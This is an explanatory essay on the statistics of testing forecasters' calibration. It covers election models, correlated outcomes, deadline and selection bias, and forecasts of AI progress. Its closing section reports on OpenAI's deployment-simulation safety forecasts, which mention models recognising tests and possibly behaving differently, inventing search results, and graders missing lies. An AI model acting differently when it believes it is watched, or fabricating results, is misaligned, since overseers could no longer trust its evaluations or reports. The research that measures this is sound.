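The figures in the table are right for the Brier score, but scoring by average absolute error gives different results under Grimmer and colleagues' own formula, although they say the results are the same. On absolute error, the higher of two forecasts for the favourite scores better whenever the favourite wins more than half the elections. The oracle is therefore 95% likely to be ahead of every one of these rivals after three elections, but a forecaster who always said 100% would beat the oracle just as easily.

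### Fifty-one states, few outcomes

State results seem to offer a way out. Grimmer and colleagues show why they help less than one would hope, using the variance of a forecaster's measured accuracy over *T* elections with *N* states each. If ρ is the correlation between being right in one state and being right in another in the same year, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{NT} + \frac{\sigma^2\rho}{T}.$$

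Adding states shrinks the first term but not the second, which shrinks only with more elections. At a correlation of 0.2, the 51 results in each election are equivalent to 4.6 independent ones, and splitting them into thousands of counties could not raise that number above five.

A more realistic version of the simulation treated FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model as the truth and drew whole electoral maps from it, with 40,000 simulated histories of 1,000 elections each. The oracle was that model's own forecast, and its rivals were the 2020 forecasts of *The Economist* and the site The Cycle, prices from the betting market PredictIt, and FiveThirtyEight's 2016 forecast. The table shows how many elections it took until the oracle reliably had the better record.

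| Rival | State-level Brier score | Electoral votes, squared error | Electoral votes, absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FiveThirtyEight 2016 | 14 | 29 | 39 |
| The Cycle | 17 | 529 | 653 |
| *The Economist* | 21 | 302 | over 1,000 |
| PredictIt | 22 | 33 | 44 |

Even with the state-level score, it takes 56 to 88 years to distinguish the true probabilities from a four-year-old forecast or a rival's. The rankings don't show which of the rival forecasters was better, because the simulation took FiveThirtyEight's probabilities as the true ones.

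These waits are probably too short. Every simulated election repeats the same campaign with the same forecasts, while real campaigns and forecasts differ from one election to the next. The model may also have made the states too independent. In *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*, Gelman, Hullman and colleagues (2020) noticed that in September 2020 the model gave Donald Trump a 30% chance of losing the election if he won California, which could hardly happen except in a Republican landslide. They concluded that the model's correlations between states were too low. If that was still true of the final version, the simulated maps contain more information than real ones.

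People still treat one election as many outcomes. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reports that the betting exchange Kalshi "decisively" outperformed poll-based models in 2024. Kalshi's average Brier score in the national race was 0.185, against 0.241 to 0.252 for the models, but these are averages of 30 daily scores for one event. Kalshi's average price gave Trump about a 57% chance and the models gave him 50% or 51%, so his victory was only about 1.1 times as probable under Kalshi's price as under the models. If Kamala Harris had won, the models would have scored better. Kalshi also beat the models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven. Crane and Strumpf acknowledge in footnotes that the markets aren't independent and that the daily results are correlated.

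### Vote shares, and whether significance is the right standard

Andrew Gelman, who helped build *The Economist*'s model, accepts much of this. In the 2020 article, he and his colleagues had already pointed out that ten past elections don't give 500 independent state results. They also discussed a graph of FiveThirtyEight's record, in which events given a 20% chance happened 14% of the time and events given an 80% chance happened 88%. The graph drew on hundreds of thousands of predictions from only a few election years, so it is weak evidence that FiveThirtyEight was underconfident.

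In *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?*, Gelman (2024) objects to scoring forecasts only on who won. He argues that forecasters predict margins, and that nobody would have called the 1984 landslide a coin toss. A landslide gives almost no useful feedback to someone who predicts only the winner, and the outcome of a near-tie like 2000 is mostly luck, but a predicted vote share can be checked against the result in both cases.

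Testing a forecaster on vote shares instead of wins and losses helps more when elections are less close. In an example from Gelman and colleagues, a candidate is forecast to get 54% of the vote, with a standard deviation of two points, and needs 51.7% to win. Suppose the forecast is always two points too high, so the candidate's true expected share is 52%. If errors are normally distributed and elections are independent, a two-sided 5% test detects the error with 80% power after eight elections using vote shares, or 14 using wins and losses. If the forecast is 58% and the true expected share is 56%, the test still needs eight elections using vote shares, but about 190 using wins and losses. American elections have mostly been close since 2000, so in practice the gain is nearer to the first case. Detecting a one-point error takes 32 elections even with vote shares.

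Grimmer and colleagues replied that a forecaster who began in 1980 and was right 85% of the time would not reliably outperform the coin until 2028, and that a better-informed pundit would be harder to beat. G. Elliott Morris of FiveThirtyEight agreed that the coin is a poor benchmark, since coin flips don't reflect known facts such as Wyoming's tendency to vote Republican. He suggested comparing forecasters with a pundit who starts from each state's previous result.

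The two sides barely disagree about ranking serious forecasts. In *Why forecast an election that's too close to call?*, Gelman writes that past results can rule out forecasts like the 99% chance that some gave Hillary Clinton in 2016, but that telling reasonable forecasts apart could take hundreds of years. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 30% chance that year and the *New York Times* gave him 15%, so his victory favours FiveThirtyEight's forecast by only two to one.

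Daigle (2024), in *Election predictions can't be proven*, accepts the numbers but rejects statistical significance as the standard. Daigle argues that science needs a high bar because other work will build on its findings, but investors and voters have to act before anything could pass a significance test. They can look at the model's assumptions and at the forecaster's record on other questions, such as races for Congress. This seems right for someone who only has to decide what probability to use. Grimmer and colleagues answer that skill at forecasting Congress may not carry over to the presidency, which is a reason to give that evidence less weight but not to ignore it. Daigle's argument doesn't support a forecaster's claim to have a proven record, however.

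### Grouping questions by shared cause

A tester can allow for shared causes by listing them before seeing the outcomes and putting the questions that depend on each one into a group. All the state results from one election belong together, as do all the questions that hang on one court ruling. (Forecasts of AI progress need the same treatment, since one unusually fast year can settle many of them.)

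The tester can then use a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups of questions with replacement instead of single questions. If the resulting 95% interval for the average error excludes zero, the tester concludes that the forecaster is miscalibrated.

*Pseudo-Panel Event Studies* (2026), a paper on measuring effects on earnings and employment, uses a bootstrap that draws 200 samples of groups and repeats the whole estimate on each. In the simplest case, the resulting margin of error is about a tenth larger than the standard formula gives. The bootstrap also helps show when a result depends on very few people. Leaving out comparisons involving a single high-earning man changed one of the paper's estimates by 7.7 percentage points.

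The method is unreliable with few groups. A common alternative, the wild cluster bootstrap, keeps every group but randomly chooses, for each one, whether to flip the sign of all its errors. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) applies it to 484 observations of market forecasts, grouped by the economic data release they concern. One p-value rises from 0.009 to 0.018, and another from 0.042 to 0.057, which is no longer significant at the 5% level. With only five groups there are 32 patterns of signs, and at least two of them are as extreme as the real record, so the two-sided p-value can't be below 1/16. Five elections therefore can't show miscalibration at the 5% level with this test, however many states each contains.

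When the correlation between outcomes is unknown, the tester can calculate how large it would have to be for the result to lose significance at the 5% level. The earlier record of 40 events in 200 forecasts of 10% had a two-sided p-value of 0.00003, calculated as if the outcomes were independent. By the normal approximation, a correlation of only 0.024 between all pairs of outcomes would raise that p-value above 5%. If the questions instead came in 50 unrelated groups of four, the result would remain just significant even if the four outcomes in each group were always identical. The record would then be equivalent to ten events in 50 independent forecasts, which gives a p-value of 0.049.

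### Questions that enter the record because of their answers

Correlation makes a record less informative than its size suggests, and selecting which outcomes to include can also bias it. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives 1,000 events a 5% chance each, and 50 of them happen. Someone later compiles a record of all 50, but only one in five of the events that didn't happen. In that record, 50 of 240 events happened, or 21%, so the forecaster wrongly appears miscalibrated. Collecting more outcomes in the same way only makes this false conclusion look more certain.

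Researchers who test AI forecasters on past events often create this problem by writing the questions afterwards from news reports, which mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found one data set that asked whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. They judged that over 90% of that data set's questions were too specific in this way. News reports also leave out some outcomes. If a company closes early in the year, few articles will prompt a question about its third-quarter revenue, although zero would have been a valid answer.

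Deadlines cause a less obvious kind of selection. A question about whether an event will happen within ten years can resolve "yes" at any time, but usually can't resolve "no" until the ten years are over. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives 100 independent events a 30% chance of happening within ten years, and the risk is constant. After three years, about ten events have happened and 90 questions are still open. All the resolved questions are "yes", so the event rate among them is 100%, far above the correct 30%. Counting the open questions as "no" would give about 10%, which is too low.

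Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated 100,000 independent events and a forecaster who knew their exact probabilities. At every check before the last deadline, the forecasts looked too low. Lehmann then examined 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions, 35 of which had deadlines after the data were collected. Including those 35 raised the observed frequency by 1.47 percentage points for the same forecasts. A shift of that size would be enough to make a calibrated forecaster with a long record look miscalibrated.

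The remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is already known. Metaculus does this in its public track record. Paleka and colleagues recommend much the same rule, keeping a question only if every possible answer could have been checked by now. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set, and at least 10% in another, broke it. The rule can mean a long wait. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake probabilities for California, and Lehmann points out that nobody can check them directly until 2038. Forecasters can avoid the wait by also giving a probability for each year.

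The best protection against all these problems is to fix in advance the full set of questions, their deadlines and the rule for which forecast counts, and then to report every question. The list should also include a rule for questions that someone later cancels as ambiguous, because disputed questions are unlikely to be a random sample.

### Testing many forecasters

Forecasters can be selected too. If a tester checks 100 calibrated forecasters at the 5% level, about five will fail by chance. If their records are independent, the probability that at least one fails is 99.4%. A journalist who reports only the worst of the 100 therefore has almost no evidence that this forecaster is miscalibrated, even though the p-value is small.

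The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 100 forecasters, a p-value of at most 0.05% is then needed to declare any one of them miscalibrated. This keeps the chance of wrongly declaring even one forecaster miscalibrated at or below 5%, even if their records are correlated. By the usual formula for independent outcomes, a two-sided test with 80% power then needs 191 outcomes instead of 86 to detect that events forecast at 10% actually happen 20% of the time.

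A tester who can accept a small share of false findings can use a milder rule, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05%, and judges every forecaster up to that point miscalibrated. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of those judgments will be false.

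Forecasters who answer the same questions don't have independent records. In the extreme case, 100 calibrated forecasters give identical forecasts, so a test with a false positive rate of exactly 5% flags all of them as miscalibrated one time in 20 and none of them otherwise. The average is still five false positives, but a tester who sees all 100 flagged might easily conclude that the whole field is overconfident.

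The top of a ranking is no more reliable than the bottom. In the example of the 100 policy questions, a gambler could guess which party will win and forecast 80% on every question. If the guess is right, the gambler's Brier score is about 0.16, which is better than the honest forecaster's 0.25. If it is wrong, the score is about 0.52. The gambler does worse on average but beats the honest forecaster half the time, and in a large contest some gambler will almost certainly come first. Paleka and colleagues therefore recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods. Each period needs new questions and new forecast dates, so that no single election can decide the results of more than one.

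## Forecasts of AI progress: what the resolved records show

Errors in forecasts about AI are especially likely to share a cause. If AI improves faster than a forecaster expected for a few years, their forecasts for mathematics, programming and general knowledge will all be too low. Many forecasts made since 2022 have resolved, and a large share of them were too low. How strongly this shows miscalibration depends on how many separate surprises there were and whether the forecasters stated testable probabilities.

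### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people made forecasts about threats to humanity. Some were superforecasters, people with very good records on earlier questions, mostly about geopolitics. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, biological and nuclear weapons, and climate technology.

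The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a gap in accuracy of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles. The gap was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant in accuracy.

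Individual participants did not beat a simple rule of predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Such questions add little to a calibration test, because an event not happening is very weak evidence against a forecast that gave it a low probability.

The similar averages also don't show that both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, against median forecasts of 0.32 and 0.60 million. The experts were closer on AI but further off on both climate questions, perhaps because they expected faster technical change in general.

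Participants gave probabilities, so the 38 outcomes permit a calibration test, but a weak one. The table uses the formula for the effective number of outcomes. The middle column assumes the same correlation between the errors on every pair of questions. The last column assumes that the questions split evenly into four subjects, with no correlation between errors on different subjects.

| Correlation | Effective outcomes, all 38 correlated | Effective outcomes, four unrelated subjects |
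|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 27.7 | 35.0 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 0.1 | 8.1 | 20.5 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 14.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 7.2 |

If the outcomes of all 38 questions have a pairwise correlation of 0.2, they provide less information than five independent outcomes. That is too few for a two-sided test at the 5% level to show that a forecaster who always says 50% is miscalibrated.

### Four surprises, or one

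The Institute's account gives both groups' probabilities for four AI results. Three are scores on the language-model tests MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts | Experts' probability ÷ superforecasters' |
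|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| All four, if independent | 0.0031% | 0.20% | 65 |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally would then be 98% sure that the experts' forecasts were better.

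Suppose instead that the pace of AI progress alone determines all four results. The least likely result needs the fastest pace, so whenever it happens, the other three happen too. The superforecasters gave the least likely result a 2.3% chance and the experts gave it 8.6%, so the evidence favours the experts by only 3.7 to 1. A reader who initially trusted both groups equally would now put 79% of their trust in the experts.

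The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. In a middle case, each result depends half on the shared pace and half on its own luck, so the normally distributed quantities that decide the results have a correlation of 0.5. The chance of all four results is then 0.43% on the superforecasters' figures and 3.1% on the experts', about 7 times as high.

These ratios compare the two groups but don't show whether either was miscalibrated. That depends on what the percentages mean. The Institute describes them as probabilities of "the achieved outcomes". For a test score, that could be the probability that the score would fall in a range containing the result, or the probability that it would be at least as high as the result.

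Under the range reading, a low figure doesn't necessarily indicate miscalibration. A calibrated forecaster who divides the possible scores into ten equally likely ranges will always have given 10% to the range that contains the actual score. The comparison between the groups would still be fair, as long as both were judged on the same range.

Under the threshold reading, the comparison is rougher, because it also counts scores that no AI reached. But each figure is then a one-sided p-value, which for a calibrated forecaster is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Multiplying four such numbers gives a small product even for a calibrated forecaster, so the product isn't itself a p-value. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the correction. If *P* is the product of four independent p-values and *L* = −ln *P*, the combined p-value is

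$$P\left(1+L+\frac{L^2}{2}+\frac{L^3}{6}\right).$$

This gives 0.008 for the superforecasters and 0.13 for the experts, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the superforecasters' group forecast as too low but would not reject the experts'.

That evidence of miscalibration is fragile. The Olympiad question asked in which year AI would win gold, so it could enter a set of questions resolved by 2025 only if the medal came early, which is the bias Lehmann found in forecasts of unscheduled events. Without this question, the ratio between the groups falls from 65 to 17, and the combined p-values rise to 0.040 and 0.28. The 38 questions also included other indicators of AI progress, and a tester who picks out the most striking results can't take the p-value at face value.

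Fisher's formula also requires the p-values to be independent. Twice their average is a valid p-value however they depend on one another, and it comes to 0.19 for the superforecasters and 0.49 for the experts. So the four outcomes don't show that either group was miscalibrated unless the tester assumes they were at least partly independent.

### Eighty per cent ranges from 421 people

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, ran a survey on what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, and the research organisation Epoch AI published an analysis of the results. Most of the 421 respondents found the survey through the site's newsletter and posts. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so they were unusually optimistic about AI progress.

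Respondents could add an 80% range to their forecasts, which makes a calibration test possible.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% of 149 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% of 146 |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% | 70.0% of 130 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% of 127 |
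| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% of 132 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16bn | $30.4bn | 57.7% of 111 |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% of 111 |

Of the 906 ranges, 77.5% contained the result, but there were only seven results. When the OSWorld figure changed from 66.3% to 72.6% after publication, the correct answer changed for all 127 people at once. If we treat each question as one observation, the average hit rate is 76.7%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 87%. The survey therefore doesn't show that the respondents as a group were miscalibrated, though its results are consistent with moderate overconfidence.

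The 111 ranges for the revenue question can't be treated as independent, because all 47 misses have the same cause. If the ranges were independent, a hit rate of 57.7% would be almost impossible for calibrated forecasters. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a year, and Epoch AI found that many respondents had extrapolated growth of two or three times, partly from an out-of-date starting figure.

Each respondent gave at most seven ranges. If the questions were independent, a one-sided test at the 5% level would require at least four misses out of seven to show overconfidence, and someone whose true hit rate was 50% would miss that many only half the time.

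The medians allow a separate test for bias, because results should land above a calibrated median about half the time. Five of the seven results did, and luck alone would produce five or more 23% of the time. On FrontierMath, timing mattered more than any general bias. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the median went from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it. A tester who hadn't chosen in advance which forecasts to count could have reported an error in either direction.

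Survey respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its published risk ratings. The median estimate was 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and 65% for model autonomy. All three ratings went up. Three independent events with those probabilities would all happen 12% of the time, so these outcomes don't show that the group was miscalibrated either. A fourth question, about persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

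### Forecasts that events have overtaken

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviews 18 months of forecasts, many of them from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

Todd found results above the typical forecast on five subjects:

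- On FrontierMath, Todd forecast 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most. AI had reached 94% by September.
- On the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd's forecast of 23% for the end of 2026 was again well above average, and AI had reached 53% a year before the deadline.
- Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person three hours. It did so in the spring.
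- Most expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The figure was 5.7%.
- Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. They had $100 billion by July.

If these were five independent, fairly chosen questions, there would be a 3% chance that all five results landed above a calibrated median, which is low enough to reject calibration in a one-sided test at 5%. But only the forecast about work tasks had reached its deadline when Todd wrote in October. A record score can't fall, so by then a year-end forecast could already have proved too low but not yet too high. This is the same deadline bias as in the Olympiad question. For the questions about 2026, the bias will disappear at the end of the year.

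According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the longest tasks that AI could complete 80% of the time took people 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. The median forecasts of this time horizon for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, a new measurement reached 3 hours 6 minutes. This showed that the public's median was too low, but a calibration test would need the probability that forecasters gave to such a result.

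The FrontierMath forecast of 32% will still be far too low whatever happens by December, because the score has already reached 94%. But a reviewer can't yet work out how common errors like this are among all the forecasts for the same year. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on output or employment by now.

Todd's own record includes ranges as well as medians. Three of five results fell inside the ranges, although two of those three were still provisional. In both misses, the range was far too low. If Todd meant the ranges to hold 80% of the time and the questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of five 26% of the time. For 90% ranges, that chance is 8%. Neither probability is low enough to show that Todd is miscalibrated.

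The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would not solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The survey shows that the typical researcher expected much slower progress, but a median date doesn't give a probability for 2026, so we can't tell how surprised a calibrated researcher should have been. Todd had given a 7% probability by December 2027. A bet on one event forecast at 7% can multiply a bettor's money by at most 14, and it takes a factor of 20 to show miscalibration at the 5% level.

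### Scenarios and predictions without probabilities

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measure the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario. An indicator that has moved half as far as it did in the scenario has a pace of 50%. They put overall progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a preliminary update in July 2026 raised this to about 75%.

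The errors went in both directions. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. It had OpenAI's annualised revenue at $18 billion by the end of the year, and the actual figure was about $20 billion. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete ran at 1.04 times the pace of the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve published with it, which contained an error.

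This grading can't test calibration, because the scenario attaches no probabilities to its predictions. It also can't cleanly test for bias, because, as Todd points out, the scenario described its writers' most likely path, and their median dates were later. If long delays are possible but large speed-ups are not, events will usually run slower than the most likely path, even when the forecaster is calibrated. A pace of 65% or 75% is therefore compatible with good forecasting, though it does mean that at least one prominent forecast of AI progress was too fast.

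The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry, has published predictions since 2018 and graded 69 of them: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It publicly grades every prediction after a year, which removes much of the selection bias that distorts other records. But it never gave probabilities for its predictions, so the 69 outcomes are consistent with almost any verdict on its calibration. The table assumes that the forecasters had assigned every prediction the same probability and that the outcomes were independent, and uses a two-sided test at the 5% level.

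| If they had said | Expected hits | Verdict on 33 full hits |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20.7 | convicted of saying too little |
| 50% | 34.5 | not convicted |
| 70% | 48.3 | convicted of saying too much |

The partial hits are a bigger problem. Counting them as hits raises the total to 46, and the record would then no longer show that a forecaster who had said 70% every time was miscalibrated. The writers grade their own predictions and advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion.

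The report also claims to be better at predicting what AI companies will build and sell than what investors and governments will do. Up to the 2024 predictions, seven of its ten predictions about industry were full hits, compared with two of its eight about investment and geopolitics. If the predictions were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 15% of the time, and more often if someone chose the categories after seeing which did well.

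In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. This had not happened by the one-year deadline, so the prediction was a miss, but it had come true by 2022. If the writers had given a probability for each year, they could have earned credit for predicting the event and lost some for getting the date wrong.

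### Professionals against bots

Other records compare human forecasters with AI systems. Metaculus runs regular tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same questions. For a question that resolves "yes", the score is

$$100 \times \ln\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{professionals' probability}},$$

so a negative average means that the professionals did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 with a two-sided p-value of 0.935. A gap that small with a p-value that high implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, from which the last interval in the table follows. The other figures come from Metaculus' report on the spring season.

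| Season | Average score of the bots against the professionals | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 |

The summer's p-value of 0.935 is no stronger evidence of equality than the spring's two-sided p-value of about 0.49. The summer gap was smaller, but its interval is wider and includes a six-point lead for the professionals, which the spring interval excludes. The difference in the fourth quarter of 2024 was also not significant, and its interval extended to a lead of almost 19 points.

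An equivalence test is the right way to check whether the teams are equally good. Suppose a gap of less than three points either way is too small to matter. To show at the 5% level that the true gap is that small, the whole 90% interval has to lie between −3 and 3. It ran from about −4.3 to 1.8 in the spring and from about −5.5 to 5.0 in the summer, so neither season shows that the teams are equal. If scores vary as much as they did in the spring, and questions are independent, two equally good teams would need about 310 shared questions, compared with the spring tournament's 99, to have an 80% chance of passing the test.

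The bots caught up a great deal in accuracy over the seasons, and the intervals for the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap. This result doesn't measure the bots' calibration.

The same reasoning applies to a claim about *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Each of 39 superforecasters received 20 questions from a set of 200, and the benchmark uses the median answer to each question, from an average of eight people. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute reports one-sided tests of equal accuracy, with p-values of 0.41 for the best AI system, from Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind.

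A one-sided p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors. The 95% interval then runs from about 3.0 standard errors in that direction to 0.9 in the other. For Cassi's system, it runs from about 2.2 in that direction to 1.7 in the other. Both intervals include zero, but they also include gaps of more than two standard errors. Even more systems would have been "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters on a noisier benchmark.

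The Institute itself acknowledges that the intervals overlap substantially, and that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time. It planned to survey superforecasters again in the fall of 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that some of the benchmark's supposedly harder questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really database lookups, and that the leading systems may mostly be repackaging market prices. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute could test the second objection by hiding the prices from the systems.

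"Likely parity" is a fair summary of a best guess. The Institute would demonstrate parity if it named the largest gap it considers unimportant and showed that the interval fits within it. The 2022 tournament results need the same test before anyone can say that superforecasters and experts were equally accurate on its 38 questions.

### What the underestimation is enough to prove

Superforecasters are the group with the most evidence against them. They gave low probabilities to the AI results that occurred by 2025, and their later forecasts for FrontierMath and revenue were also too low. This evidence fits the claim that their group forecasts put too little probability on fast AI progress, but that claim doesn't extend to their forecasts in general. They tended to overestimate progress on climate technology, and a forecast of no change did well on most of the 38 questions.

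Even the narrow charge is hard to prove if the pace of AI over a few years counts as one outcome. The superforecasters' four probabilities averaged 9.7%. Suppose that in each of several independent periods, a group gives about a 10% chance to progress at least as fast as what then happens. Fisher's method gives a combined p-value of 0.056 after two periods and 0.032 after three, so proving the charge at the 5% level in a one-sided test would take three such surprises in a row. If each period lasts two or three years, that requires six to nine years of forecasts.

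The forecasts made in 2025 belong to a second period, or at least to the start of one. Most of the published figures are medians. If a result is above the median, forecasters might have given a 45% chance or a 1% chance to a result at least that high. Only the 1% chance would add much to the case that they are miscalibrated. The panel's organisers could settle this by publishing the probability each group gave, for every question that reaches its deadline.

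The evidence that other groups are miscalibrated is weaker. The tournament's experts also underestimated AI progress, but not by enough to show miscalibration, even if the four results were independent. The respondents to the 2025 survey were close on most benchmarks. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than occurred, and Todd judges that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Only on revenue were almost everyone's forecasts too low. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would have annual revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But these forecasts cover only a few companies' sales during a single boom.

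People who use these forecasts can adjust how much they trust each group before there is enough evidence to show that either is miscalibrated. Suppose that superforecasters give a 10% chance to some new AI result and experts give it 25%. A user who trusted both groups equally before the tournament would have forecast 17.5%. If the four surprises amount to only one independent surprise, the user should now give the experts a weight of 79%, which raises the forecast to 22%. If the four were independent, the weight is 98% and the forecast is 25%. The correlation between the surprises greatly affects whether they show that superforecasters are miscalibrated, but it changes this user's forecast by only three percentage points.

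## AI companies' safety forecasts: what deployment data can check

Forecasts of AI progress resolve slowly. A company that forecasts how often its own model will misbehave gets outcomes much faster, because people have hundreds of thousands of conversations with a popular chatbot within days of its release.

OpenAI makes such forecasts by replaying old conversations with a new model, a method it calls deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the steps:

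1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Have another AI model grade every reply for each tracked misbehaviour. The share of replies that it flags is the forecast, which the team then freezes.
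5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the rates.

The study tracks 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven are kinds of harmful content, such as hate speech, and nine are signs of misalignment, such as inventing web search results. It uses about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. The team made 60 forecasts, one per category for each of three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), but froze only the 20 for GPT-5.4 before seeing the outcomes.

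Real conversations have the advantage that models rarely classify them as tests. Models might behave differently in a conversation they classify as a test. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified nearly all ordinary safety and capability tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

The same grader judges the simulated and the real replies. If it misses half the lies in each set, the forecast can match the measured rate perfectly even though both are half the true rate.

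### Three hypotheses registered in advance

Williams and colleagues registered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. They expected the simulation to beat a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. They also expected it to beat forecasts based on "challenging prompts", OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Finally, they expected no new kind of misalignment to occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

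For the first two hypotheses, they scored a forecast rate *p* against *k* cases in *n* real replies as

$$-\frac{k\ln p+(n-k)\ln(1-p)}{n},$$

where lower is better. They then averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over the categories. If the methods were equally good, each category's difference would be as likely to favour one as the other, so the p-value is the share of all possible patterns of signs that favour the simulation at least as much as the real pattern does.

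The simulation scored better than the previous model's rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.6567). It scored better than the challenging prompts in six of the nine categories where both were available (p = 0.0469). The p-values changed a good deal along the way:

| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
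|---|---|---|
| March 6, before the release | 0.642 | 0.135 |
| April 20, with an improved simulation, outcomes still unseen | 0.199 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after seeing the outcomes | 0.657 | 0.047 |

Only the March forecasts were made before the release, and with those neither comparison was significant. Both final corrections made the simulation look worse, so the team doesn't seem to have fixed errors selectively in its own favour. But Williams and colleagues rightly say that the final p-value of 0.0469 is not a confirmatory result. Nine categories allow 512 patterns of signs, and 24 of them were at least as favourable as the observed one. Two more such patterns would have raised the p-value above 5%. The calculation also assumes that the categories are independent.

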